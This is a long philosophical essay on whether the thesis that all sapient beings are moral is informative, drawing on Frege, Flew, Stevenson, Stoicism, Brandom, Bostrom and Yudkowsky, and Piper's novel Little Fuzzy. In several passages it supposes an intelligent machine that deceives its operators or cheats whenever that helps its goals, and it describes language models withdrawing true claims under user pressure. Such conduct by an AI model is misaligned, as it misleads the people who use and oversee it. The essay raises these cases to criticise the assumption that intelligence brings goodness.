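# Defining "sapient" and "moral": when the claim that all sapient beings are moral says something

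## The thesis that all sapient beings are moral, and how it could be empty

Sapience is the higher mental capacity that people ordinarily attribute to adult humans but not to mice. Some people hold that any being with this capacity must also be moral, whether evolution or engineers produced it. This thesis belongs to ethics and to metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and what, if anything, makes them true. "Sapient" and "moral" each have several meanings in current use. The thesis is an open question under some pairs of meanings, but under others it is true and gives no information about any mind.

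Sapience is easy to confuse with sentience, the capacity to feel or experience. Science fiction has blurred the meaning of "sentient" by using it for intelligent, talking aliens. In ethics, as the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, explains, the word covers only the ability to feel pain and pleasure. By that definition, a dull animal that can feel pain is sentient and a brilliant robot that cannot feel it is not. "Sapience" has at least four senses: wisdom, answerability to reasons, reflective self-awareness, and goal-achieving intelligence. McKeown, in *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*, writes of "sentient or sapient" artificial intelligences, which leaves room for a machine with only one of the two capacities.

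A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally. Human babies are moral patients but not yet moral agents. Calling a being morally good is a stronger claim than calling it a moral agent, because it means the being reliably does what is right. An embezzler is a moral agent, so others can blame him, but he is not morally good.

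People apply the thesis to machines because, if intelligence brought morality with it, building a more intelligent machine would also be a way of building a safer one. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung criticizes the view that a superintelligence, an artificial mind vastly superior to human ones, necessarily has morally adequate goals, and gives two grounds on which someone might hold it. The first is that general intelligence and the ability to reason about morality depend on each other. The second combines moral realism, the view that there are moral facts whatever anyone thinks about them, with moral internalism, the view that whoever sincerely judges an act morally required is motivated, at least to some degree, to do it.

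The forum post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* makes a related argument. If there are moral facts, then intelligent beings tend to have more true moral beliefs, because they tend to have more true beliefs in general. The post adds that moral beliefs constrain what a being finally aims at, and concludes that superintelligent agents are "very likely to be moral". It is harder to establish how widely people believe anything like this. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe it as an unspoken assumption, and the pseudonymous essayist A. Nobody calls it a common misconception, but both sources are critics of the idea.

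### How a claim can be true, or well defended, and still uninformative

A tautology is a sentence that is true by its logical form, such as "all moral sapient beings are moral". Any sentence with the same pattern, such as "all striped cats are striped", is also true. Nobody defends the thesis in that form, but a definition of "sapient" or "moral" can make it equivalent to a tautology.

An analytic truth is a sentence that is true because of what its words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) contrasts "pediatricians are doctors", which is analytic, with "pediatricians are rich", which is synthetic because its truth also depends on facts about pediatricians. The logician Gottlob Frege tested for analytic truths by replacing a word with its definition and checking whether the result was a logical truth. "All pediatricians are doctors" becomes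 "all doctors that specialize on children are doctors", which is a logical truth. Similarly, "all bachelors are unmarried" becomes "all unmarried men are unmarried". But "all bachelors are lonely" becomes "all unmarried men are lonely", which is not a logical truth and has to be checked against the facts.

Suppose someone defines "sapient" as "highly intelligent and morally good". By Frege's substitution, the thesis becomes "all highly intelligent and morally good beings are morally good". A clever villain can't refute this, because he doesn't count as sapient under the definition. For the same reason, the thesis doesn't help a person worried about a machine, who would have to know that the machine was good before calling it sapient.

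The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) has a similar example. Let a "raimex" be, by stipulation, a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Then "raimexes are rational" is necessary and certain, and anyone can know it without examining a raimex. The entry also gives a condition that such stipulations should meet, called conservativeness. Adding the new word must not let anyone prove a sentence in the old vocabulary that they could not prove before. No stipulation can make Mercury larger than Venus, and no stipulation about "sapient" can make it true that a given intelligent machine will not deceive its operators, because that sentence does not contain the word. The operators can still ask whether the machine is sapient in the stipulated sense, but to answer they must first find out whether it is morally good, which is what they wanted to know.

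Circular definitions can cause a different problem, though some are harmless. Mathematicians define the powers of a number m by saying that m⁰ is 1 and that each further power is the previous one times m, so any power can be worked out by going back to m⁰. Other circular definitions leave some cases unsettled. In the encyclopedia's example, a thing has the property G if it is Socrates, or if it is Plato and has G, or if it is Aristotle and lacks G. Socrates therefore has G, and everybody else except Plato and Aristotle lacks it. The definition is consistent with Plato either having G or lacking it. If we suppose that Aristotle has G, it follows that he lacks it, and if we suppose that he lacks it, it follows that he has it.

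Some definitions of "sapient" and "moral" can leave a machine in Plato's position. Suppose "sapient" means intelligent and moral, and "moral" means acting as some sapient being acts. Now suppose an intelligent machine lies whenever lying benefits it, while every other sapient being is honest. If the machine is sapient, then some sapient being acts as it does, so it is moral and therefore sapient. If it is not sapient, then no sapient being acts as it does, so it is not moral and therefore not sapient. The definitions settle easy cases, such as a stone, but not whether this machine is sapient or moral.

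An argument for the thesis can also assume its conclusion. For example, someone might argue that sapient beings understand what matters, that whoever understands what matters acts rightly, and that sapient beings therefore act rightly. This reasoning is valid, but a person who doubts the conclusion will want to know why a being could not understand what matters and still act badly. If the only reply is that a being that acted badly would not really have understood, the argument gives the doubter no new reason to accept the thesis, though the thesis could still be true and informative.

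The last way the thesis can be empty requires no trick with meanings, only that there are no sapient beings. In standard logic, "all S are M" is equivalent to "nothing is S without being M", so it is true whenever there are no S. Logicians call such sentences vacuously true. If no machine is yet sapient, in whichever sense is meant, then "all sapient machines are moral" is true today, and so is "all sapient machines are murderers". Likewise, if sapience means a perfect wisdom that no being has ever reached, every claim about all sapient beings is vacuously true. Humans are sapient in most senses of the word, so the thesis as a whole is usually not vacuous, but the part about machines may be.

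### Saving the claim by changing the word

Empty claims usually start with content and lose it in the course of an argument. Flew (1975) gave the best-known illustration in *Thinking about Thinking*. A Scottish chauvinist reads in his Sunday paper about a sex maniac in Sidcup, in the south of England, and exclaims that no Scot would do such a thing. The next Sunday he reads about the even more scandalous conduct of Mr Angus MacSporran in Aberdeen. This is a counterexample, so he ought to withdraw his claim, perhaps replacing it with a weaker one about most Scots or some. Instead he says, "No true Scotsman would do such a thing!"

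Imagine a gifted poisoner who plans well, reasons well and reflects on her own motives, and who kills for money. If "moral" means "morally good", she is a counterexample to the thesis, as Mr MacSporran is to the Scotsman's claim in Flew's example. If a defender of the thesis answers that she is not *truly* sapient, and can point to no failing except the murders, he has turned a claim about sapient beings into a rule about when to use the word "sapient". The honest response is to weaken the claim to "most" or "some" sapient beings, as Flew recommended to the Scotsman.

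It can be legitimate, however, to reply that a counterexample is "not truly" a member of the group. If someone claims that all fish breathe through gills and a critic mentions whales, the reply that whales are not truly fish is sound, because zoologists can tell a whale from a fish by its ancestry and its milk without considering how it breathes. *Is Flew's No True Scotsman Fallacy a True Fallacy?* (2017) likewise argues that the move may be legitimate in some contexts, including conversations about classification. To show in the same way that the poisoner is not truly sapient, a defender of the thesis would have to find some deficit in her, perhaps in her foresight or her grasp of reasons, that an examiner could detect without knowing about the poisonings.

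In 1938 the American philosopher Charles Stevenson described a way of redefining words that doesn't need a counterexample to prompt it. A persuasive definition gives "a new conceptual meaning to a familiar word" without much changing the word's emotional force. ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* recounts Stevenson's example of two people discussing a friend. One remarks on the friend's thin education and clumsy conversation, and concludes that he lacks culture. The other praises his imagination and sensitivity, and concludes that he has a deeper culture than many people with better schooling. Both admire culture, and the friend's defender has redirected that admiration to qualities the friend has. *Persuasive Definition* (Aberdein 1997) quotes a cruder example from Aldous Huxley, in which "true temperance" means a bottle of claret with each meal and three double whiskies after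 dinner.

Either word in the thesis can be redefined to make the thesis true by definition. A writer might reserve "sapient" for beings that are both intelligent and kind. The word would still be a compliment, but it would no longer apply to intelligent beings that are unkind. Redefining "moral" is more dangerous. Someone might define what is moral as whatever a sufficiently intelligent being would end up wanting. The thesis would then be true of every such being, and "moral" would still sound reassuring, even if the being wanted something dreadful.

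ICAR objects that Stevenson, in his example, describes only the friend's defender as persuading, when the critic with his schoolroom notion of culture has also picked a definition that suits his verdict. Likewise, a sceptic who insists that "sapient" just means good at achieving goals has chosen a definition that makes the thesis much easier to attack.

We therefore need a test for telling fair redefinitions from unfair ones, and there is some disagreement about what it should be. Aberdein examines Keith Burgess-Jackson's proposal that a redefinition is legitimate if it settles only borderline cases of the word and has a theory behind it. He objects that the redefiner's own theory may be what made the cases look borderline, in which case almost any redefinition with a theory would pass. He proposes that the speaker must disclose the theory behind the new meaning and justify using the old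 word instead of coining a new one. Astronomers met this kind of demand when they redefined "planet" after Copernicus, because they could point to the same lights in the sky as before. Nobody can point to sapience in that way, so someone redefining "sapient" has to rely on some core meaning that both sides already accept.

### Why truth by meaning is not always trivial

The paradox of analysis, a puzzle from the 1940s, makes it hard to conclude that every version of the thesis that is true by definition is worthless. C. H. Langford raised it as a criticism of G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher who had made the analysis of concepts central to his work. If "brother" means "male sibling", then "brothers are male siblings" should mean the same as "brothers are brothers", which is uninformative. By this reasoning, no analysis can be both correct and informative. Moore admitted in 1942 that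 he could not solve the paradox, as O'Connor (2009) recounts in *Moore and the Paradox of Analysis*.

The conclusion is hard to believe even without a solution. Frege defined number in purely logical terms, though people had counted for millennia without suspecting such a definition. Readers learn from mathematical proofs even though the proofs derive consequences from axioms and definitions those readers already accept. One family of replies, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry on analyticity, separates the content of an expression from the form in which a thinker grasps it, so two expressions can share a content without a person noticing. Whichever reply is right, a claim can be true by meaning without being obvious. A link between sapience and morality might therefore be conceptual and still be a discovery, and Kantians claim to have found one.

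Immanuel Kant would not have called such a link true by meaning. He held that some claims can be known without experience even though the predicate is not contained in the subject, and he counted 7 + 5 = 12 and the central claims of ethics among them.

A conceptual discovery differs from a stipulation in that the discoverer could have been wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on definitions distinguishes stipulative definitions, which need not match earlier usage, from descriptive ones, which can be criticized for fitting usage poorly. Someone who defines sapience as answerability to reasons and then derives morality from it, in steps others can check, has shown something. If the definition already included "good", the conclusion only repeats part of the definition.

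### "All", "necessarily all" and "usually"

The same entry distinguishes three grades of descriptive definition. The first has no actual counterexamples, as when someone identifies George Washington as the first president of the United States. The second has no possible counterexamples, as with "water is H₂O" on the widely held view that nothing else could be water. The third also gives the word's sense, which "H₂O" does not do for "water", since people understood the word long before they knew any chemistry. So a claim can be necessarily true without being true by meaning. In the same way, all sapient beings might necessarily be moral even if being moral is not part of what "sapient" means.

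| Version of the thesis | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Sapient beings are usually moral | A fair sample in which most are not |
| All sapient beings are moral | One actual sapient being that is not moral |
| Necessarily, all sapient beings are moral | One possible sapient being that is not moral, whether or not it ever exists |

The forum post's "very likely" is a "usually" claim, and the view that Dung criticises is a "necessarily" claim. The second is more reassuring, because a necessary connection would cover every machine that anyone could build, whereas a regularity among the minds that exist so far may not extend to a mind of a new design. If a sapient machine is possible, the fact that none exists yet does not make the necessary claim vacuous. But that claim is much easier to attack, since a coherent description of one exception is already a serious problem for it.

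The thesis is easily confused with its converse, that all moral beings are sapient. A claim can be true when its converse is false: all pediatricians are doctors, but most doctors are not pediatricians. If "moral" means "moral agent", most philosophers accept the converse, because they think only beings that can reason can be moral agents, though some would include other animals because of their empathy. But even if moral agency requires reasoning, a being that can reason might not behave well, or even be a moral agent, since agency might require something else too. If "moral" means "moral patient", the converse is false on most senses of "sapient", because a newborn baby is a moral patient but isn't sapient in those senses.

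### A test for emptiness

Two tests identify most empty versions of the thesis. The first is whether someone could apply the definitions of "sapient" and "moral" each without first deciding whether the other applies. The second is whether anyone can describe a counterexample. "All bachelors are unmarried" fails both tests, because nobody can identify a bachelor without settling whether he is married, and a married bachelor is a contradiction. "All bachelors are lonely" passes both. The thesis also passes if "sapient" means having goal-achieving intelligence and "moral" means morally good. An examiner could measure how well a system plans without asking whether its plans are morally good, and it is easy to describe a system that plans better than every human and cheats whenever cheating helps it reach its goals.

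W. V. O. Quine persuaded many philosophers that there is no sharp boundary between truths of meaning and truths of fact. In setting out his case, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that even if Newton had introduced "force equals mass times acceleration" as a definition of force, its standing would still have depended on how well the surrounding theory did. The test does not require a sharp boundary. It is enough to ask whether a defender of the thesis, faced with a clever and cruel being, would give up the claim or stop calling the being sapient.

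Passing the test shows that a version of the thesis has content, but not that it is true. Anyone can describe a largest prime number, and "largest" and "prime" are defined independently, yet Euclid proved that no such number exists. An argument for the thesis might similarly show that the description of the brilliant cheat contains a hidden contradiction, but its premises would have to be ones that someone who doubts the thesis could accept.

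## What "sapient" can mean

Some definitions of "sapient" already include virtue, which makes the claim that all sapient beings are moral empty. Others use words such as "reasons" and "responsible", which have both moral and non-moral uses, so two readers can interpret the same definition differently. All four senses of "sapient" therefore need checking for moral content.

### Wisdom

"Sapient" comes from the Latin *sapiens*, "wise", which Roman writers also used for the sage, the ideal person of Stoic philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) describes the Stoic sage as someone who had attained "moral and intellectual perfection". If sapience is the wisdom of a sage, the claim that all sapient beings are moral is trivially true, because anyone with a moral failing is not a sage.

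The Stoics reached this view by an argument set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry on Stoicism. They held that virtue is perfected human reason. Reason's highest achievement is knowledge, so each virtue is a form of knowledge. Courage, for example, is knowledge of what a person should endure and what she should fear. Nobody can have this knowledge on its own, because it also requires knowing what one should do, how people acquire knowledge and how nature works. So whoever has one virtue has them all. The Stoics also thought that a person either has knowledge or lacks it, and they concluded the same about virtue. Sedley (2005) adds in *Stoicism* that, in their view, only the wise have virtue and, paradoxically, beauty, freedom and power.

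This all-or-nothing standard makes wisdom very hard to test for. *The Stoic Sage* (Pigliucci, 2017) discusses one Stoic definition of wisdom as knowledge of human and divine matters. The definition contains no moral word, but human matters include what one should do. If knowledge comes only as a whole, a cruel physicist does not strictly know any physics. An examiner therefore couldn't test a machine for wisdom with history and physics exams alone, and would have to establish that the machine was virtuous before crediting it with knowledge of anything.

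If "sapient" is used in a weaker sense, to mean only having reason, the Stoics would have rejected the thesis that all sapient beings are moral. They held that children are born without reason and acquire it as they grow up, so every mature human has it. They also held that most adults live with false opinions about what is good, so a person could have reason and still be vicious.

Sages were also so rare that the Stoics were unsure whether there had ever been one, though Socrates and Diogenes of Sinope were possible candidates. Even Panaetius, the head of the school, said he was still a long way from wisdom. A thesis about sages is therefore close to vacuously true, and it leaves out nearly everyone whose conduct could worry us.

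The everyday sense of "wise" is less demanding. A wise grandmother can have faults, and one person can be wiser than another. But most of us would call a patient, far-sighted murderer cunning rather than wise, so the everyday sense still requires enough morality to rule out the worst counterexamples.

### Answerability to reasons

A thermometer that reads 20 degrees and a woman who knows that it is 20 degrees both register the temperature correctly. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* that when we call her state knowledge, we are placing it in "the logical space of reasons" rather than describing it. In that space, people justify what they say and must be able to do so. The thermometer has no place there because it cannot justify its reading.

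Sellars's former colleague Robert Brandom (2018) built an account of sapience on this idea in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*. He uses the word only for the kind of understanding that comes with using concepts in a language, and contrasts it with the sentience that humans share with many other animals. His account starts from a much simpler ability, responding differently to different things. Iron can do this, since it rusts in some surroundings and not in others, so the ability cannot be enough for thought.

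Reliable labelling is not enough either, because a label describes a thing only if something follows from applying it. Brandom imagines a wand that lights up whenever it points at something "grivey". Its owner finds that doorknobs and cats are grivey, and that windowshades and dogs are not. She may never make a mistake, but she has no idea what she has found out about the cat, because nothing follows from its being grivey. Coloured stickers on boxes in an attic are just as uninformative until someone explains that red means throw away, green means keep and yellow means sort later. A person who sees a red sticker can then conclude that the box is to be thrown away.

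A parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" at red things is in the same position as the wand's owner. It has a label for red things but no concept of red, because it does not know that red things are coloured or that they cannot be wholly green. When a man reports that a traffic light is red, his hearers can use what he said as a premise and conclude that the traffic ought to stop. They can learn from the parrot's squawk that something red is nearby, but only as they would learn it from a photocell.

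Speakers can draw conclusions well or badly, so norms are part of the account from the start. In Brandom's view, a person who makes a claim commits herself to it and to what follows from it. She also needs to be entitled to the claim, and others can always ask what entitles her. To understand her, they have to keep track of what she is committed to, what would entitle her to it, and what it rules out. Suppose she says that the last train leaves at ten. A friend may ask how she knows, and she can point to the timetable. If she later proposes catching the eleven o'clock, the friend can object that she has already ruled it out, and she must give up either the claim or the proposal.

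Brandom (2014), in *From German Idealism to American Pragmatism—and Back*, traces this picture to Kant. He reads Kant as holding that a thinker who makes a judgement takes on a responsibility to fit it together with her others by drawing consequences, finding reasons and rejecting whatever conflicts. Hegel, as Brandom reads him, added that the norms come from a public practice in which people recognise one another as answerable.

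### Whether the norms of inference are moral norms

Even if sapient beings are by definition responsible for what they claim, it does not follow that they are by definition moral. An accountant is responsible for her arithmetic, but a mistake in arithmetic is not immoral.

A blackmailer tells a woman that he has her letters, that her husband will recognise the handwriting, and that he will post them on Friday unless she pays. Everything he says is true, and he has good evidence for it. He can answer any challenge, and he relies on her to draw the right conclusion. He breaks no norm of inference, but what he is doing is vile. A charity's treasurer who adds up the donations wrongly, despite taking every reasonable care, breaks a norm of inference without doing anything morally wrong.

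A being can therefore meet either set of norms while breaking the other. If "sapient" means answerable to reasons and "moral" means morally good, the thesis is substantive. It becomes trivial if "moral" only means "subject to norms of some kind", a sense in which the blackmailer is also moral.

Giving reasons plausibly depends on a minimum of honesty, since claims would be worthless if most speakers didn't care whether they were true. A defender of the thesis might appeal to this, but the practice requires only that most speakers be honest most of the time. It can survive many liars, and a truthful blackmailer does not threaten it at all. Kantian arguments from reason to morality involve more steps, and they would have to show that something is wrong with the blackmailer's reasoning as well as his conduct.

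### Self-awareness and responsiveness to reasons

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, define sapience as "a set of capacities associated with higher intelligence". Their two examples are self-awareness and being "reason-responsive". They describe sapience and sentience as two properties that people commonly link to moral status, the standing of a moral patient. On the view they outline, a sentient machine would have some moral status, as a mouse does, and one that also had the sapience of a normal human adult would have the same status as a human.

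The definition is meant to be rough. It gives examples instead of a complete list and does not specify how many of the capacities a being needs. At least one of them, self-awareness, has no moral content. A swindler who knows exactly what he is doing and why is more self-aware than one who deceives himself about it, but that does not make him morally better.

"Reason-responsive" is harder to interpret. A woman who snatches her hand from a hot stove is not responding to a reason in the relevant sense, but she is if she leaves a building because a colleague tells her it is on fire. If self-interested reasons like this one are enough, the definition has no moral content and the swindler meets it. If a sapient being must also be able to recognise moral reasons, sapience includes a large part of moral agency. If it must reliably act on them, sapient beings are morally good by definition, and the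 thesis is as empty as it was for the sage.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not choose between these readings. They did not need to, because they were using sapience to work out how others should treat a machine. They can hardly have meant that sapient beings always act on moral reasons, since they also discuss how to ensure that machines more intelligent than humans use their intelligence "for good rather than ill". But the definition can mislead someone who uses it to argue that all sapient beings are moral. They could easily show that a machine responds to ordinary reasons, call it sapient on that basis, and then conclude that it will respond to moral ones.

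### A court that has to define sapience

In H. Beam Piper's science-fiction novel *Little Fuzzy* (1962), the outcome of a murder trial depends on the definition of sapience. A company controls the planet Zarathustra on the understanding that it has no intelligent natives. Jack Holloway, a prospector, befriends small furry creatures called Fuzzies, and Leonard Kellogg, a company employee, kicks one to death. If the Fuzzies are sapient, Kellogg is a murderer and the company will lose the planet. Reactor's *More Than Teddy Bears* explains that the Fuzzies do not meet a rule of thumb that sapient beings talk and build fires.

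In Project Gutenberg's text of the novel, the company's lawyer opens the debate by demanding a definition of sapience, but neither side has one. The company's psychologist, Ernst Mallin, testifies that only a sapient mind "thinks and knows that it is thinking". In this account, a rabbit that one dog has chased will run from another because it cannot tell the two apart. A sapient being can group red objects into a class called apples and then think about redness or food in general.

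Mallin is wired to a lie detector, a globe that turns red when a witness says something he does not believe. The Navy has just discovered that the Fuzzies speak, mostly at pitches too high for human ears, and the Fuzzies have greeted Holloway in court by crying "Pappy Jack". Mallin claims that they learned the words by rote and use them as a signal, which would make them like Brandom's parrot. The globe turns red, and he has to admit that the name is a symbol for Holloway.

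The court finally adopts a definition from a Navy psychologist, Lieutenant Ybarra. A sapient being thinks consciously, in logical sequence, and in terms other than sense data. It uses symbols, and it can imagine something that does not exist and then work to make it real. The definition doesn't mention right and wrong, sympathy, or keeping promises. A court could apply every part of it without forming an opinion of the Fuzzies' character, so it passes the test of independent definitions. The judges then rule that the Fuzzies are entitled to the respect of other sapient beings and to the full protection of the law, which makes them moral patients even though nobody asks whether they behave well.

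Kellogg is sapient by the same definition. During Mallin's testimony, Kellogg admits to himself that he knew his victim was a person when he killed her. The company's lawyer is sapient too, and he had four Fuzzies turned loose in front of a hunting party, hoping the hunters would kill them. Piper also distinguishes sapience from wisdom. After the verdict, one scientist suggests that the Fuzzies may be even wiser than humans, and his fiancée laughs and says they are like little children.

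### Goal-achieving intelligence

Intelligence in the fourth sense is the ability to steer towards a goal by working out which actions lead there. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, is an example. Its programmers were not champions themselves, so they could not have won by deciding in advance what it should do in every position. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that the programmers had to give up predicting its individual moves, but could still predict that its moves would tend to steer the game towards positions that count as wins under the rules of chess. A toaster lacks this ability. It has a purpose, but only its designer has any idea what that is, and the toaster cannot foresee what will happen if someone puts a cloth in it.

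The chess program Deep Blue could not even play draughts, and few people would call it sapient. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that such programs lacked generality. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, and neither can learn the other's work, but a human can learn both by watching them. Humans have even walked on the Moon, although their ancestors never had to cope with a vacuum. Goal-achieving intelligence should probably count as sapience only if it extends to many kinds of goals in unfamiliar surroundings.

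This ability has no moral content, however general it is. That is why the thesis passed both tests for emptiness when "sapient" had this sense and "moral" meant morally good. Bostrom uses "intelligence" in much the same instrumental sense when he argues that it puts almost no limit on what a being wants. A defender of the thesis may object that this ability is only cleverness and should not be called sapience. That is a fair objection to the choice of word, but it does not address worries about what a clever machine might do.

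### An ape, an infant, a strategist and a language model

The same being can be sapient in one of the four senses and not in another. The table below applies the senses to a chimpanzee, a newborn baby, a ruthless strategist and a language model. The strategist ruins his rivals for profit and can defend every step of his planning. The language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, produces fluent arguments on almost any subject.

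| | Stoic wisdom | Answerability to reasons | Self-awareness and responsiveness to reasons | Goal-achieving intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | No | No, according to Brandom, but disputed | Possibly some elements | Some |
| Newborn baby | No | Not yet | Not yet | Very little |
| Ruthless strategist | No | Yes | Yes, unless it requires acting on moral reasons | Yes |
| Fluent language model | No | Disputed | Disputed | Depends on what it can do besides argue |

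Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat infants and great apes as borderline cases. Infants are a problem for the view that full moral status requires sapience, and some philosophers respond that belonging to a normally sapient kind is enough. But a newborn's conduct cannot be a counterexample to the claim that all sapient beings are moral, because a newborn is not sapient in any of the four senses.

The strategist can be a counterexample because he is sapient in every sense except the Stoic one and is not morally good. If such a person is possible, the "necessarily all" version of the thesis is false in those senses. The plain "all" version is also false in those senses if such a person has ever lived, which is hard to doubt. A defender could use the Stoic sense, or insist that responsiveness to reasons includes acting on moral ones, but either move puts morality into the definition. Otherwise the defender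 needs an independent defect in the strategist, as with the poisoner, or a weaker sense of "moral".

The language model is the hardest to classify. It does well on the test that the parrot fails. When asked about a red ball, it will answer that the ball is coloured and cannot be wholly green, and it can explain what evidence would justify calling the ball red. Brandom gave his lectures in 2018, before language models could do this well, but he mentioned the prospect of "artificial sapience in non-sentient (because nonliving) computers", so on his account a lack of feeling does not rule out sapience.

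It is less clear that the model commits itself to anything. If a user points out a contradiction, it may withdraw one of its claims, as a responsible speaker would. But it may also withdraw a true claim because the user keeps insisting it is false, which looks more like yielding to pressure than responding to a reason. It may contradict itself in its next conversation, with no record of the first. When its advice turns out to be wrong, people tend to hold the company that runs it responsible. None of this is decisive, since humans also forget what they said and give in to pressure. But we can hold a human to an earlier promise, which we often can't do with a model.

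Brandom does not mind if people call the parrot's labels "concepts" of a kind, as long as they don't assume the labels have everything that comes with full descriptive concepts. Likewise, someone may call a language model sapient because it argues well, but that easy standard does not justify conclusions that hold only for beings who take responsibility for what they say.

### Degrees of sapience and the word "all"

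Goal-achieving intelligence comes in degrees, but Stoic wisdom does not, because a person either has the knowledge of a sage or does not. A being can also have only some of the capacities in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's set, but their definition does not rank beings in a single order. A chimpanzee might be more self-aware than a language model and much worse at following an argument, and the definition gives no way to decide which is more sapient.

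Ybarra, Piper's psychologist, tells the court that sapient thought is "thinking of a radically different kind", but he also allows that nonsapient animals have occasional flashes of conscious thought when they meet something new. He reports a colleague's suggestion that drastic changes in the environment may have forced some animals to think consciously for longer and longer, until it became a habit. On that account, a human differs in kind from a rabbit, but there may have been no first sapient animal.

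Brandom draws a sharp line between labelling things and describing them, and distinguishes further levels above description. For example, a creature may be able to describe things without being able to separate what it claims from its act of claiming it. Understanding a speaker who says "if Frege is correct, then meaning depends on inference" requires this separation, because she has not claimed that Frege is correct. Each level requires the ones below it, so a being that can describe things can still have more or less of what Brandom calls sapience.

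In *Evolution and the Kantian Worldview*, Risjord (2006) objects to drawing a sharp line between sentience and sapience. He discusses experiments and field studies on transitive inference in animals, such as reasoning from "A outranks B" and "B outranks C" to "A outranks C". He argues that if animals are merely sentient, we cannot understand how human thought could have evolved. He concludes that there must be degrees of normativity, and that sentience and sapience are the two ends of a continuum. Crows and Amazon parrots have also matched pairs of items by whether the two items in each pair are the same or different, so real parrots may understand more than the parrot in Brandom's example.

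The classical American pragmatists, as Brandom himself describes them, would have sided with Risjord. Peirce, James and Dewey saw a physicist's reasoning as continuous with the practical intelligence of a hunter and the skill of an animal predator, since all three learn by trying something, checking the result and trying again. Brandom can answer them because he separates what counts as using a concept from how creatures came to do it. A gradual process can produce a real difference, as when a child who once only repeated words becomes someone who can be held to what she says. But Brandom's distinction does not remove the period in her childhood when neither "yes" nor "no" is the right answer to whether she is using concepts.

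If sapience comes in degrees, "all sapient beings are moral" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how sapient a being has to be. "All tall people are good at basketball" has the same defect. A movable threshold also gives a defender of the thesis an easy way to dismiss counterexamples. If someone points to an embezzler of average foresight, he can reply that only beings with outstanding foresight count as sapient, and he can raise the threshold again for the strategist. None of these thresholds has to refer to morality, but if he chooses each one to exclude the latest counterexample, he is making the same move as Flew's Scotsman. To avoid this, he has to fix the threshold before he looks at how anyone behaves.

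He could also drop "all" and claim that more sapient beings tend to be more moral. A single ruthless strategist does not refute this, just as one heavy smoker who lives to ninety does not refute the claim that smoking shortens lives. But this claim needs a way to rank beings by sapience. A measure of goal-achieving intelligence might provide one, but an open-ended list of capacities does not.

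## What "moral" can mean

A strategist who ruins his rivals for profit is not morally good. But people can blame him for what he does, as they cannot blame a landslide, and he may sincerely think that his rivals ought to keep their promises. He is moral in some senses and not in others, so whether he is a counterexample to the claim that all sapient beings are moral depends on which sense of "moral" the claim uses.

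"Is moral" can mean four things. Three are being a moral agent, being morally good and being a moral patient. The fourth is having a moral code or making moral judgements, as a woman does when she calls a punishment unfair. McCarney observes in *The Concept of Morality* that "moral" contrasts with both "immoral" and "non-moral". A cruel man is immoral, whereas a landslide is non-moral. The man can be immoral only because he is moral in the sense of being a moral agent.

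### How an argument slides from "moral agent" to "morally good"

Suppose a man shoots his business partner for the insurance money. He knew that it was wrong and he could have refrained, so he is a moral agent. Someone might then argue as follows:

1. Anyone who can act for moral reasons and answer for his actions is a moral being.
2. The murderer can do both.
3. So the murderer is a moral being.
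4. Moral beings do not kill for money.
5. So the murderer does not kill for money.

The conclusion is false, although every premise sounds reasonable. Step 1 is true if "moral being" means a moral agent, but step 4 is true only if it means a morally good one. If we use either meaning throughout, one of the two steps is false.

The mistake is harder to notice when the argument is about a sapient machine. We know that the murderer killed his partner, so we look for the error. We haven't yet seen how the machine will behave, and we want to believe that it won't kill for money. But if a machine meets the conditions for moral agency, whatever they are, it follows only that we could hold it responsible. Similarly, even if we ought to consider a machine's interests, it doesn't follow that it will consider ours.

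### Codes that people have, and a code that rational people would endorse

Having a moral code is the hardest of the four predicates to define, because people also live by codes that are not moral, such as tax law and the rules of chess. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* (revised January 2025), Joshua Gert and Bernard Gert distinguish two senses of "morality". In the descriptive sense, a morality is a code of conduct that a society or group endorses, or that an individual accepts for her own behaviour. In the normative sense, morality is the code that all rational people would endorse under specified conditions. They compare the two senses to two ways of studying food. We can study what people regard as food, which includes some things nobody can digest, or what they would regard as food if they were rational and fully informed.

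Moralities in the descriptive sense vary widely. If someone grows up believing that it is morally wrong for adult men to wear shorts, that belief is part of his morality. A society might value loyalty so highly that it does not consider a loyal act immoral even when the act badly harms innocent outsiders. According to the Gerts, all such codes share only some concern with avoiding harm to at least some people. An anthropologist can describe such a code without approving of it. If "moral" means having a morality in this sense, the thesis is only that sapient beings have codes, and a society of slaveholders would count as evidence for it.

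Even this weak version has some content, because the Gerts count a guide to behaviour as a person's morality only if she would be willing for others to follow it. A swindler whose one rule is to cheat whenever he can get away with it does not want his customers to adopt the rule, so it is not his morality. If he has no other code, he is a sapient being without a morality, which makes the thesis false even in the descriptive sense.

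Researchers do not always make clear which sense they are using. The Gerts cite a 2023 survey by Karina Vida and colleagues of nearly 100 papers on moral questions in artificial intelligence and language processing. It was often unclear whether the papers treated morality as something to describe or also to prescribe. The distinction matters when someone reports that a machine has learned morality, because a machine that predicts what most people would condemn has learned about a descriptive morality, and the people it learned from may be wrong.

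In the normative sense, morality is a code that anyone who meets certain intellectual and volitional conditions would endorse. Those conditions almost always include being rational, and philosophers typically call a person who meets them a moral agent. So every moral agent would, by definition, endorse the moral code. If "sapient" means rational in the same sense, and sapient beings also meet any other conditions, then we can conclude without examining any sapient beings that all of them are moral agents and would endorse the moral code.

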